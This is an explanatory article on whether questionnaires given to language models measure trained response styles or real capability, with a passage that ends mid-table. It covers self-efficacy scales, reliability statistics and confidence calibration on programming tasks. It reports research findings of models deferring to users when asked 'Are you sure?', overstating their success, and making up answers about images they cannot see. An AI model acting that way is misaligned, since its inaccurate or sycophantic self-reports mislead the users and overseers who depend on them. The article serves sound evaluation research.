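# Whether standardised questionnaires measure trained response styles or genuine capabilities in language models

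## What a questionnaire score can mean when a language model answers

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). A standardised questionnaire is a fixed set of statements that every respondent rates on the same scale, so people's totals can be compared. Psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people, but in the last few years researchers have also given them to language models and read the totals as signs that a model is agreeable, cautious about risk, left-leaning or sure of its own abilities. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff point out in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) that much of what people claim to know about the psychological character of these models rests on such scores.

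A questionnaire score is a self-report, meaning the model's own rating of itself. It may have little to do with the model's capabilities (what it can do when tested on a task) or its dispositions (what it tends to do when it has a choice). Developers train models to describe themselves in particular ways, and that training alone could produce a consistent pattern of answers.

The example throughout is the statement "I can always manage to solve difficult problems if I try hard enough," the first of ten items in a questionnaire about self-efficacy. In *The General Self-Efficacy Scale (GSE)*, Schwarzer and Jerusalem describe self-efficacy as an optimistic belief that one can perform new or difficult tasks and cope with adversity. That belief is the scale's construct, the quality it is supposed to measure. Respondents rate each item from 1 ("not at all true") to 4 ("exactly true"), and the ten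 ratings add up to a total between 10 and 40. In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave the scale to ten models. They put the adult norm at 29.55, close to a 3 on every item.

### From item to number

A person can read a questionnaire item and circle a number, but for a model the researcher has to write a prompt. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) built each prompt from a preamble, the item and a postamble. The preamble introduces the statement and may include a short biography for the model to adopt, and the postamble lists the permitted answers. The researchers combined 50 biographies (a person who likes remodelling homes, say) with different instructions, so that each model took the test 1,250 times and the answers varied enough for statistics. Meyer and colleagues left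 biographies out and treated each model, in its default state, as a single respondent. The first study therefore measured models playing many parts, while the second measured the part each model's training left as the default. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, note that when a prompt includes a persona, the same text is both the measuring instrument and part of the respondent.

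The researcher then has to turn the model's output into a number. One method uses token probabilities. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at the position where the answer should begin, and the researcher looks only at the answer options. If "1" gets 0.05, "2" gets 0.15, "3" gets 0.50 and "4" gets 0.30, the most probable answer is 3 and the average rating is 3.05. The other method takes the number from text the model writes. Software can restrict the output to the four valid answers, or the model can answer freely and a second step can sort the reply into one of the four.

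These methods can give different results. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that probabilities were the sensible choice for base models, which are trained only to predict text and follow instructions too poorly to give a usable reply. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions and answer as an assistant, often begin with a phrase such as "My answer is", so the probabilities at the first position may describe an answer the model never writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports this mismatch. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on ten open models, using 32 million simulated answers to political surveys, and found that the method made a significant difference to how well the answers matched those of real people. Their models were predicting other people's answers, so the ranking of methods may not carry over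 to self-description, but the dependence on method is a worry either way. Companies that sell access to closed models often reveal only a few of the probabilities, or none, so written answers are the practical choice for those models.

### Rival explanations of a high rating

Suppose the model answers 4. The straightforward reading is that it can solve difficult problems. For that reading to hold, the capability must be connected to the rating, so that a weaker model would have given a lower number. The score could also reflect a disposition, since the item is partly about trying. A model that keeps working at a hard problem where another would stop has a tendency that "try hard enough" describes fairly well, whether or not it finds the solution.

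The 4 may instead come from socially desirable responding, which means choosing the answers that make the respondent look good. Confidence usually makes a person look better than helplessness does, but the flattering answer is less obvious for an AI assistant, because modesty about being a machine may look just as good. Jackson and colleagues saw both approaches to this item. GPT-5 tied "effort" to its own capacity to process problems, while a Qwen model rejected the notion as inapplicable.

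The item's content may also have no effect on the answer. Directional response bias is a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says. The familiar human case is acquiescence, or yea-saying. Acquiescence and socially desirable responding are both response styles, which are regular ways of answering that do not come from the quality being measured. Another is avoiding the ends of the scale. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models standing in for human survey respondents, found that people chose an extreme option 27% of the time and OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini 2.4% of the time. A 3 from such a model may reflect this avoidance rather than moderate confidence.

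Finally, the model may be imitating people. Its training text contains a lot of human self-description, and people tend to answer with a 3 or a 4.

Three checks help to show whether a model's answer to a self-efficacy item reflects a trained response style or a genuine capability. A researcher can reverse the item so that agreement indicates less self-efficacy ("Difficult problems usually defeat me, however hard I try"), reword it without changing its meaning, or follow it with a set of hard problems.

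| Source of the 4 | Reversed item | Reworded item | Hard problems afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Low rating | Same rating | Models with higher ratings solve more |
| Disposition to persist | Low rating | Same rating | Longer effort before stopping, perhaps without more solutions |
| Socially desirable responding | Low rating, if admitting defeat looks bad | Changes if agreement becomes less flattering | No dependable link with results |
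| Directional response bias | High rating again | Same rating, unless the options or their labels change | No dependable link with results |
| Imitation of people | Low rating, because most people would disagree | Follows what people usually answer to the new wording | No dependable link with the model's own results |

Reversing an item exposes directional bias, and Meyer and colleagues build an equation on that logic to separate bias from trait. Reversal cannot distinguish the other four explanations, because they all lead to a low rating on the reversed item. Meyer and colleagues make this point about social desirability, noting that a model that always picks the flattering answer looks like a model with a trait in their analysis. Reversed items also often contain a negation, which models handle unreliably, so a 4 on both versions could be a misreading rather than directional bias.

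The follow-up test is the most informative check, but one model and one test are not enough. A model that answers 4 regardless of the question might also happen to be excellent at hard problems. To connect the rating with the capability, a researcher needs to compare several models of different ability, or one model on tasks of different difficulty, and see whether the ratings change accordingly. More than one explanation can also apply to the same rating. If it comes partly from imitation and partly from yea-saying, it is useful to ask how much each contributes.

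### How training could produce a self-description

A base model can answer a questionnaire item by text prediction alone. Given the item and the scale, it continues the document in a way that resembles its training text. People wrote most documents of this sort, so the likely continuation is an answer a person would give. The training objective does not compare that answer with how well the model itself solves problems.

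Assistant training then teaches the model to answer as a particular character. Developers train it on examples of good replies and on judgements about which replies are better, and some publish detailed specifications of the character they want. A model that has learned to open with cheerful offers of help may also rate itself confidently. If its training discouraged claims to human qualities, it may rate itself 1 on any item that mentions effort or coping. Jackson and colleagues warn that such low scores reflect a mismatch between the item and the respondent and have no bearing on capability. Training could produce both habits without changing which problems the model can solve. In principle, developers could also reward self-ratings that match the model's results, and the scores would then provide some useful evidence of capability.

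Meyer and colleagues doubt that assistant training also explains directional bias. If training taught assistants to agree, every model should lean towards the same end of the scale, but some models in their panel leaned high and others low. The study included no base models, so the question remains open.

### Why consistent answers can still be invalid

*Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two standards that psychologists apply to any test. Reliability is how well scores agree across repetitions, items or versions of the test. Validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure, or whether the evidence supports a given interpretation of the score. One important kind is predictive validity, which is how well the score predicts separately measured behaviour or performance.

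The usual index of consistency between items is Cronbach's alpha:

α = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the item variances) / (variance of the total score)]

Here k is the number of items, and the variances are taken across respondents. If people who give a high rating to one item also give high ratings to the rest, the total scores vary more, the fraction shrinks and alpha approaches 1. Schwarzer and Jerusalem report alphas between .76 and .90 for their scale in samples from 23 nations.

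A respondent who answers "4" to all ten items, regardless of content, scores 40, the maximum, every time, so repeated testing shows perfect consistency. Cronbach's alpha needs more than one respondent, so this example adds three others, who always answer 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Each item then has a variance of 1.25, and the ten item variances sum to 12.5. The totals are 10, 20, 30 and 40, with a variance of 125. Alpha is (10/9) × (1 − 12.5/125) = 1, the highest possible value, even though all four respondents ignored the content of every item.

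Reverse-keyed items would have made these four respondents detectable. If five of the ten items were reverse-keyed, scoring would turn each answer x on those items into 5 − x, and all four respondents would total 25. The variance of the total would be zero, and the scale would no longer appear coherent. The General Self-Efficacy Scale has no reverse-keyed items. Agreement with every item counts towards a higher score, so its scoring instructions call for no recoding.

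Five of the 56 language models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number to every item of a 300-item personality questionnaire. A scale can also be reliable without such uniform answers and still not be valid. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire whose items were drawn from the behaviour of language models rather than from human traits. Its five-factor structure was stable and reliable, but four of the five factors predicted neither people's impressions of a model's behaviour nor objective measures of it.

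Serapio-García and colleagues tested 18 models and judged the personality scores of some to be reliable and valid under specific prompts, with stronger evidence for larger and instruction-tuned models. Much of their evidence for validity consists of correlations with other psychometric tests, such as a second personality inventory. Those correlations are useful, but a model could also produce them by describing itself in the same way on each questionnaire. The researchers also found that personality prompts changed the social media posts a model wrote. This is better evidence of a link with behaviour, though it concerns personalities they had asked the model to adopt.

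### Ratings and right answers

Psychologists also use tests with right and wrong answers, and reviews of the field often cover these together with questionnaires. *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers both self-report inventories and false-belief tasks. In the best-known false-belief task, Sally puts a ball in a basket, and the ball is then moved without her knowing. To answer correctly, the respondent has to work out that Sally still believes the ball is in the basket.

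The self-efficacy item "I can always manage to solve difficult problems if I try hard enough" has no answer key. A rating of 4, the highest, may be unjustified, but showing that requires evidence from outside the questionnaire. A model that answers 4 to every item therefore gets the maximum self-efficacy score. On a four-option exam with the correct answers spread evenly over the options, always choosing the same option scores 25%, which is chance. Performance tests have other problems, including the possibility that a model saw the questions in training, but a fixed habit of answering does not normally earn a high score on them.

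### The case for questionnaires, and Pikuliak's objection

Questionnaires are quick to administer. A person can complete Schwarzer and Jerusalem's scale in about four minutes, and a model can complete it in ten short prompts or just one. The wording is the same for every respondent, and human norms already exist. A researcher needs only the model's written answers, so the method works even when the model's internals are inaccessible. Wang and colleagues make the more ambitious argument that nobody can test a general-purpose system on every task it will meet, but that a well-chosen construct might predict its performance on tasks no one has thought of yet.

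In people, questionnaire scores can predict outcomes outside the test. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which personality scores predicted health, the quality of family relationships and choice of occupation, and Schwarzer and Jerusalem report that self-efficacy before surgery predicted the recovery of cardiac patients over half a year. These relationships are often modest. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that correlations between broad personality traits and specific behaviour in people rarely exceed .20, or about 4% of the variance. Stated intentions about one particular behaviour correlate with it more strongly, at around .47, or 22% of the variance. A weak link between a general questionnaire and a single task would therefore not by itself distinguish models from people. Wang and colleagues also caution that a test may be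 valid for people but invalid for an AI system, even one trained on human text.

Pikuliak (2024), in *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models*, objects that researchers using these tests tend to assume that a model's survey answers indicate how it behaves elsewhere, that it can introspect and report what it finds, and that it holds consistent views. Pikuliak thinks models are even more prone than people to demand characteristics, meaning answers that suit the prompt rather than address the question. The surveys were also not designed to detect non-human patterns such as random answering.

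Pikuliak reanalysed a study that had compared an early Claude model's answers with opinion polls from many countries and concluded that the model was closest to Western populations. Pikuliak scored an imaginary respondent that gave every option equal probability without reading the question. Its average similarity to the countries' answers was 0.664, compared with 0.659 for Claude. On a popular political quiz, the results of 1,000 random respondents varied so widely that most of the models in another study could not be distinguished from guessing.

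Pikuliak accepts that this does not show the models were guessing, and a second model in the opinion study beat the random baseline in every country. The examples are also old for the field. But the objection is mainly about method, so using better models would not resolve it. Pikuliak would allow self-report studies that define the behaviour in question, measure it across varied prompts and settings, and include control items and baselines.

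A respondent who picks each answer on the General Self-Efficacy Scale at random will average 25, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so roughly 95% of totals will fall between 18 and 32. The human norm of 29.55 is inside that range, so a single total of 30 from a model is weak evidence of anything. If the model scores 30 on every run, random answering is no longer a plausible explanation, but a respondent who always chose "3" would also score 30 every time.

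## General self-ratings of ability compared with performance

If a self-efficacy score reflects capability, models that perform better should rate themselves higher. Earlier studies had given models the General Self-Efficacy Scale. *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models* (2024), for instance, used it while looking for links between personality and creative performance. Jackson and colleagues paired the scale with tasks they could mark.

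The researchers tested ten models, all from 2024 or 2025, under four conditions. In one, the model rated itself without doing a task first. In each of the other three, it first did one kind of task: answering three mathematics questions, answering three common-sense questions, or writing three summaries (of an interview, a news story and a medical note). It then rated itself on the ten items and gave a brief reason for each rating. The mathematics and common-sense questions were multiple choice, and the researchers marked the summaries against lists of key points. They ran each model three times in each condition and shuffled the order of the items. The totals, which can range from 10 to 40, were as follows.

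| Model | No task | After mathematics | After common sense | After summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 19 | 31 | 17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 22 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19 | 19 | 21 | 21 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 19 | 23 | 22 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
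| Qwen3-30B | 10 | 30 | 26 | 27 |

### Stable scores that depend on the preceding task

The ratings hardly changed between runs of the same condition. Of 400 item scores (ten models, four conditions, ten items), 380 were identical in all three runs. Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.785 after the common-sense questions to 0.915 with no task. The models also differed significantly from one another in every condition, but this adds little information beyond the alphas, because in a design like this one alpha equals 1 − 1/F, where F is the test statistic for differences between models. With no task, F was 11.774, which gives 0.915. Qwen3-30B, which answered 1 to every item, raised that alpha. Without this model, it would be about 0.86, based on the published means and standard deviations.

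The mean of the 40 totals was 23.58, about six points, or a little more than one human standard deviation (5.32), below the human norm of 29.55. The models' mean still falls within the range of national averages, which runs from 20.22 in Japan to 33.19 in Costa Rica. Jackson and colleagues give the models' standard deviation as 9.78, but the 40 totals in their table have a standard deviation of about 5.0.

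xAI's Grok 4 scored 31 in every condition, mostly by answering 3. Alibaba's mid-sized Qwen3-30B scored the minimum of 10 with no task and 30 after three mathematics questions. Only the text in the conversation had changed, not the model's ability to solve difficult problems, so at least one of those scores is badly wrong as a measure of that ability. The researchers gave no feedback on the mathematics, and the smaller Qwen3-4B, which also got every question right, dropped from 29 to 19, so it is hard to explain the larger model's rise as a response to evidence of its own ability.

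### The highest and lowest items

The ten models gave their lowest ratings to a statement about being able to get one's way even when another person is opposed. Their ratings of this item summed to 11 or 12, where the lowest possible sum is 10, so nearly every model answered 1. They gave their highest ratings to "When I am confronted with a problem, I can usually find several solutions," with sums of 34 to 37 out of 40.

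A fixed habit of choosing one end of the scale could not produce that difference. In the three conditions with a task, the variance between items was 0.39 to 0.43, while the variance between models works out at 0.15 to 0.21. Ratings therefore varied about twice as much between items as between models.

It is still unclear what about the content matters. Chat assistants routinely offer several solutions, so a high rating on that item may be accurate. Developers have good reason to train an assistant to deny that it can get its way against opposition, so a model could be an excellent negotiator and still answer 1 on that item.

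### "Are you sure?" and the models' explanations

After the ratings, the researchers asked questions such as "Are you sure?" If a model revised its scores, they asked again until it said it was certain. Revisions were mostly downwards, by 1.3 points on average. Gemma 3 27B made the largest revision, cutting its total after the summaries from 21 to 10 over three follow-ups. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed doubt in several conditions but did not change any of its scores.

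Jackson and colleagues suggest that the first ratings were slightly overconfident. This is hard to accept, because the follow-up question gave the model no information about its performance. A total of 10 also describes a working model less accurately than 21 does. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been deferring to the user, but they did not measure sycophancy (the tendency to go along with what a user seems to want).

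Jackson and colleagues take their main evidence about style from the models' explanations of their ratings. Models that gave high ratings tended to explain them assertively and in human terms, while models that gave low ratings wrote cautiously about system constraints. When given no task, Qwen3-30B denied having agency, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stressed its reliance on the user's input. Both rejected ideas such as effort, intention and coping. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the scores show a "communication posture" more than competence.

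This link is suggestive, but each response contained both a rating and its explanation. If the explanation is that effort does not apply to the model, a rating of 4 would contradict it. The two are therefore almost certain to agree, and their agreement cannot show what produced them both. Assertiveness measured in the model's writing on other subjects would be much better evidence.

### How much the performance data can show

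The evidence for the claim about competence is weaker. All ten models answered every mathematics and common-sense question correctly. A correlation requires variation in both self-ratings and scores, so none could have appeared on those tasks even if the models knew their own abilities perfectly. Three correct answers also do not establish that the models were equally good, because a model that gets 70% of such questions right will get three out of three about a third of the time.

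The models differed in accuracy only on the summaries, where scores ranged from 33% to 100%. Grok 4 and GPT-4o did worst, with one acceptable summary each out of three. In that condition, Grok 4's self-efficacy total was 31, the highest of the ten models, and GPT-4o's was 21, in the lower half. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's example of a low self-rating with perfect accuracy, had a total of 18. These cases rule out a close match between self-rating and performance on the three summaries, but they provide little evidence for or against a moderate one. With ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

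Jackson and colleagues also point to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, on which a Gemini model did best and a Grok model scored below 5%, the reverse of the models' self-ratings. However, this comparison matches model families rather than versions, since the Olympiad study came out before Grok 4.

Another problem is the lack of reverse-keyed items. The differences between items show that a general tendency to choose high or low numbers is not the whole explanation, but they don't show how much it contributes to the 13-point gap between Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

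These limits do not affect Qwen3-30B's jump from 10 to 30 or the ranking with no task, because neither depends on the marked tasks. In that ranking, Qwen3-4B's self-rating placed it above every model except Grok 4. Qwen3-4B has about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough guide to its size), and nobody would expect it to solve harder problems than GPT-5. So the totals are not a usable ranking of general capability, at least with this prompt, though they could still weakly reflect it. Response style is a plausible cause, but the study had no independent measure of style to test this.

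### Items that presume a human respondent

Two items on the scale mention effort, another is about sticking to one's aims, and another is about staying calm by relying on one's coping abilities. A person who answers 1 to these is reporting something like helplessness, while a model that does so may only be denying that it has aims or feelings.

This problem extends well beyond self-efficacy. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in scores between models. It partly reflected how readily the models endorsed statements about inner experience, and partly how socially desirable the statements were. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less about inner experience. One of the largest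 drops in disagreement was on persistence, which is close to what the self-efficacy items describe.

A related experiment suggests that the denial is specific to the first person. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, looked at statements about distress, loss of control and personal flaws. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quarter of models least willing to claim these endorsed distress items at 0.19 when answering as themselves and at 0.47 when simulating a person. Confidence may not follow the same pattern, but the comparison would be easy to repeat with the self-efficacy items.

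Response format probably matters too. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected human terms in the self-efficacy study, but in the 45-questionnaire study it scored 5.52 on a dimension ranging from −10.34 to 8.05, towards the experience-claiming end. That study asked for only a number per item. Jackson and colleagues also asked for a reason, which may have prompted the model to write a disclaimer and then give a rating to match.

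In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) studied tests of sexism, racism and morality and concluded that human tests need adapting before being used on models. But adapting an item can change what it measures. In the two-process study, items about warmth and absorption stopped grouping with the rest of their scale when the researchers rephrased them in functional terms such as "I process". A self-efficacy scale without items about effort, aims or coping might suit models better, but it would be a new questionnaire, and the human norm of 29.55 would no longer apply.

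Better wording may not be enough to make self-ratings match performance. The questionnaire in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* avoids asking about inner states and reverse-keys about half its items, yet its scores correlated with human ratings of the models' behaviour at only 0.09 on average. Most of those items concern dispositions, so the result may not apply to ability, but it shows that human vocabulary is not the only obstacle to accurate self-report.

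### A self-efficacy questionnaire written for models

*Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a self-efficacy questionnaire written for language models. Its six statements cover tasks that are difficult or impossible for these models, including processing non-textual data and spotting errors in a user's question. The model rates its agreement with each statement from 0 to 100. The paper compares these ratings with the model's answers to HoneSet, an existing set of 930 user queries in the same six categories. One query asks a text-only model to judge the emotions of people in a photo.

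GPT-4 and Llama3-70b judged whether each answer fitted the corresponding statement, and the researchers settled disagreements. Li and colleagues define the confidence rate as the share of answers that fit. For non-textual data, this is the proportion of queries on which the tested model behaved as though it could see the picture, regardless of whether its answer was correct.

GPT-4 rated its ability to handle non-textual data at 0 and tried to answer 9% of queries involving such data. Mixtral-8x7B rated itself 10 but tried to answer 53%, while GLM-4 rated itself 91 but tried to answer only 21%. Mixtral could not process pictures and made up its answers, so its self-rating roughly matched its capability but not its disposition to answer.

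The category for queries with missing or false information comes closer to measuring a capability than the others, because an answer fits the statement if the model catches the problem. Across the seven models with published figures for both measures, self-ratings and rates in this category correlate at about 0.81. The correlations are slightly negative for non-textual data (−0.13) and specialised professional questions (−0.19). Seven models and one statement per category are too few to rely on, but the 0.81 correlation is some reason not to dismiss every self-rating of ability.

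Li and colleagues also changed "can" to "cannot" in the statements to see whether the ratings would reverse. They measured consistency with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Five of the eight models scored between 0.88 and 0.97. ChatGPT, Qwen-Turbo and Mistral-7B scored at or near zero, so their ratings did not reliably follow the meaning of the statements. Jackson and colleagues' scale has no such check.

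### Human metacognition questionnaires given to GPT models

The most favourable evidence for self-ratings comes from Yotov, Hadzhikoleva and colleagues (2026), in *A Conceptual Framework for Simulated Self-Assessment and Meta-Evaluation of Generative AI Models*. They had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o rate themselves from 0 to 1, in 300 separate sessions per model, on factual accuracy, up-to-date knowledge, formal structures such as tables and code, validity of sources, and terminology. They then marked the models' answers to 100 academic tasks on the same five qualities. On average, self-ratings and marks differed by 0.04 for GPT-3, 0.06 for GPT-3.5 and 0.04 for GPT-4o, well within the limit of 0.15 they had set for acceptable calibration, meaning agreement between stated confidence and actual success.

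That limit is easy to meet. If each model's five self-ratings were replaced with the averages across the three models, they would differ from the researchers' marks by 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11, and all three models would still pass. The real self-ratings were clearly closer to the marks than these averages for GPT-3 and GPT-4o, but not for GPT-3.5. The newer models also rated themselves higher on all five qualities, and the researchers' marks rose in the same order.

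So the ratings contain some information about performance, but it need not come from self-knowledge. GPT-4o explained its rating for up-to-date knowledge by writing that it was more current than GPT-3. A model trained on text about its own generation can rate itself higher without any access to how well it performs. The study compared three models from one developer, each better than the last, so it cannot distinguish self-knowledge from what a model learned about its generation in training.

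The wording of the questions raises another doubt. For factual accuracy, some questions asked how reliable the model's statements were, and others asked how likely it was to make something up. Literal answers would be high for one kind and low for the other, but GPT-4o's ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.09. Unless the researchers recoded answers to the second kind, the model gave similar ratings to both. It may have followed the general instruction, which defined 0 as a complete lack of reliability and 1 as maximum confidence.

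Yotov and colleagues also adapted questionnaires about metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) into a set of 15 statements. Five follow the Metacognitive Awareness Inventory, five follow the Self-Reflection and Insight Scale, and five are boasts meant to detect self-deception, such as a claim never to make mistakes with tables or formulas. GPT-4o scored 0.63 and 0.64 on the first two sets, where a "yes" always earns the point. It scored 1.00 on the boasts because it rejected every one in all 25 sessions. The researchers attribute this to training that discourages claims of infallibility. This is a good example of a trained response style, and because the score never varied, it could not help predict when the model would make a mistake.

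### A more decisive design

A better study would start with tasks that models fail, using questions hard and new enough for accuracy to range from perhaps 20% to 90% across the models. It would also need many questions, because the standard error of a model's accuracy can be as large as 29 percentage points with three questions but is at most 3.5 with 200.

Such a study would also need more models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between self-rating and accuracy, it would need about 29 independent models if the correlation is 0.5, and about 85 if it is 0.3. Models from the same developer resemble one another, so the number needed in practice is higher. Samples of this size are feasible, since the two-process study gave its 48-item questionnaire to 206 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run).

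Half the items should be reverse-keyed, and the models should answer both the original scale and a version without human-only terms. Some sessions should ask for explanations and others only for numbers. To measure style separately, raters who have not seen the scores could judge how assertive each model is in its writing on unrelated subjects. The analysis would then fit this equation across models:

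self-efficacy score = a + b × accuracy + c × assertiveness + error

If the scores reflect capability, b should be positive when assertiveness is held constant. If they reflect communication style, c should be positive and b close to zero. The equation could not separate the two if the most capable models were also the most assertive, so the panel would need some capable models that are not assertive and some weak models that are.

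Each model should also rate a typical AI assistant on the same items. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that a model's direct self-reports correlated with its own behaviour at only 0.04, while its reports about AI assistants in general correlated with that behaviour at 0.16. If a model's self-efficacy score predicts its accuracy no better than its rating of a typical assistant does, we have no reason to treat the score as self-knowledge.

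Finally, each model should rate itself after an easy set of problems, after a very hard set, and after a task with nothing to solve, such as copying out a paragraph. A score that reflects capability on the task should fall after the hard set. The copying task would help explain Qwen3-30B's jump from 10 to 30. If copying has the same effect, the mathematics did not cause the jump.

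## Ratings of confidence, effort and ability on particular tasks

The items on the General Self-Efficacy Scale are about difficult problems in general, so a researcher can check a model's score only against its overall record. A rating of one task is easier to check. If a model puts its chance of fixing a particular bug at 80%, the researcher can run the tests on its code. After a few hundred tasks, the researcher can see whether the model gave higher ratings to the tasks it went on to pass.

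A general scale compares models with each other, which mixes differences in ability with differences in how each model uses the scale. Suppose a weak model rates its confidence at 9 out of 10 when it is right and 8 when it is wrong, while a stronger model gives 6 and 3. The weak model has the higher average, even though each model's ratings perfectly separate its own successes from its failures. Comparing a model's ratings only with its other ratings removes the effect of any habit that applies equally to all tasks. It also doesn't require dozens of models, because one model can attempt a thousand tasks. But good results from this comparison would not make it safe to rank models by their self-ratings.

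### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well the ratings separate successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen task the model passed has a higher rating than a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Adding ten points to every rating leaves AUROC unchanged.

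Ratings are calibrated when they match actual success rates, so tasks rated at 80% should succeed 80% of the time. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the ratings separate successes from failures. It is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better.

Two models that are both right on 60% of tasks can have different Brier scores. If one always gives 90% confidence, its score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. The other might give 90% confidence on half the tasks and be right on 90% of those, then give 30% confidence on the rest and be right on 30% of those. Its score would be 0.09 on the first half and 0.21 on the second, or 0.15 overall.

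A standard decomposition explains the gap:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate it, the researcher groups tasks with similar ratings. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its actual success rate. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall rate. Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 here. The table adds two models that are also right 60% of the time. The last one has the same two groups of tasks as the 90%-or-30% model, but its ratings are 99% and 98%.

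| Stated chance of success | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 99% or 98% | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

The model that always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which tasks to give it. The model that states 99% or 98% has the worst Brier score, yet its ratings are as informative as those of the 90%-or-30% model, and anyone with a record of its results could convert them into calibrated ones. A trained habit of sounding confident therefore mainly affects calibration error, while resolution and AUROC reflect the information that the ratings carry about capability. The habit removes that information only if it makes all the ratings the same.

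### Stated confidence that hardly varies

Verbalised confidence is the number a model writes when asked how likely it is to be right. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work.

In some small models, verbalised confidence is close to a fixed habit. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B on images degraded in various ways. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, including one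 in which it was right only 22% of the time. A confidence measure taken from inside the model detected its errors well, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.99, so the model had usable information about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

A self-report can reflect a model's internal state and still be a poor guide to whether the model will succeed. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B just before it answered multiple-choice questions. That activity helped to predict the confidence the model would state, but it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59.

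### Predicting success on programming tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. They told each model not to solve the task yet, warned it that failing after predicting success would have serious consequences, and asked for its chance of success as a percentage. The model attempted the task separately. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before making its prediction.

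Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance, as measured by AUROC. More capable models were not generally better at this. The Claude models did improve with capability, though most of them still scored below several Llama and GPT models. Solving tasks and predicting which ones you can solve seem to be partly separate abilities.

In the second experiment, a model received nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task, and could accept or decline each one. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one lost $1, and the model could see its earlier results. Each task had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Across 512 sequences, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and started to make money. Its AUROC did not improve and its stated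 chances of success fell only somewhat, so it had mostly become more cautious. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero.

The models' decisions closely followed their stated probabilities. They accepted contracts above a certain probability and declined those below it. Barkan and colleagues see this as some evidence that models report their confidence reliably. However, a mismatch would have been surprising, since the model wrote its percentage and decision on the same line.

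The third experiment used 499 real software issues that each take many steps to fix. Ten models could make up to 70 tool calls (commands that the model runs on a computer), and after each one they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. All ten stayed overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more so and only GPT-4o became much less so, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the task. Only four models were significantly better at the end than at the first step at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence then gradually rose on the others too, which undid the early improvement. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than the rest.

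### Later models and harder software tasks

Kaddour and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 harder software tasks. A second copy of the model estimated the chance of success, either before any work began or after reading the finished code.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
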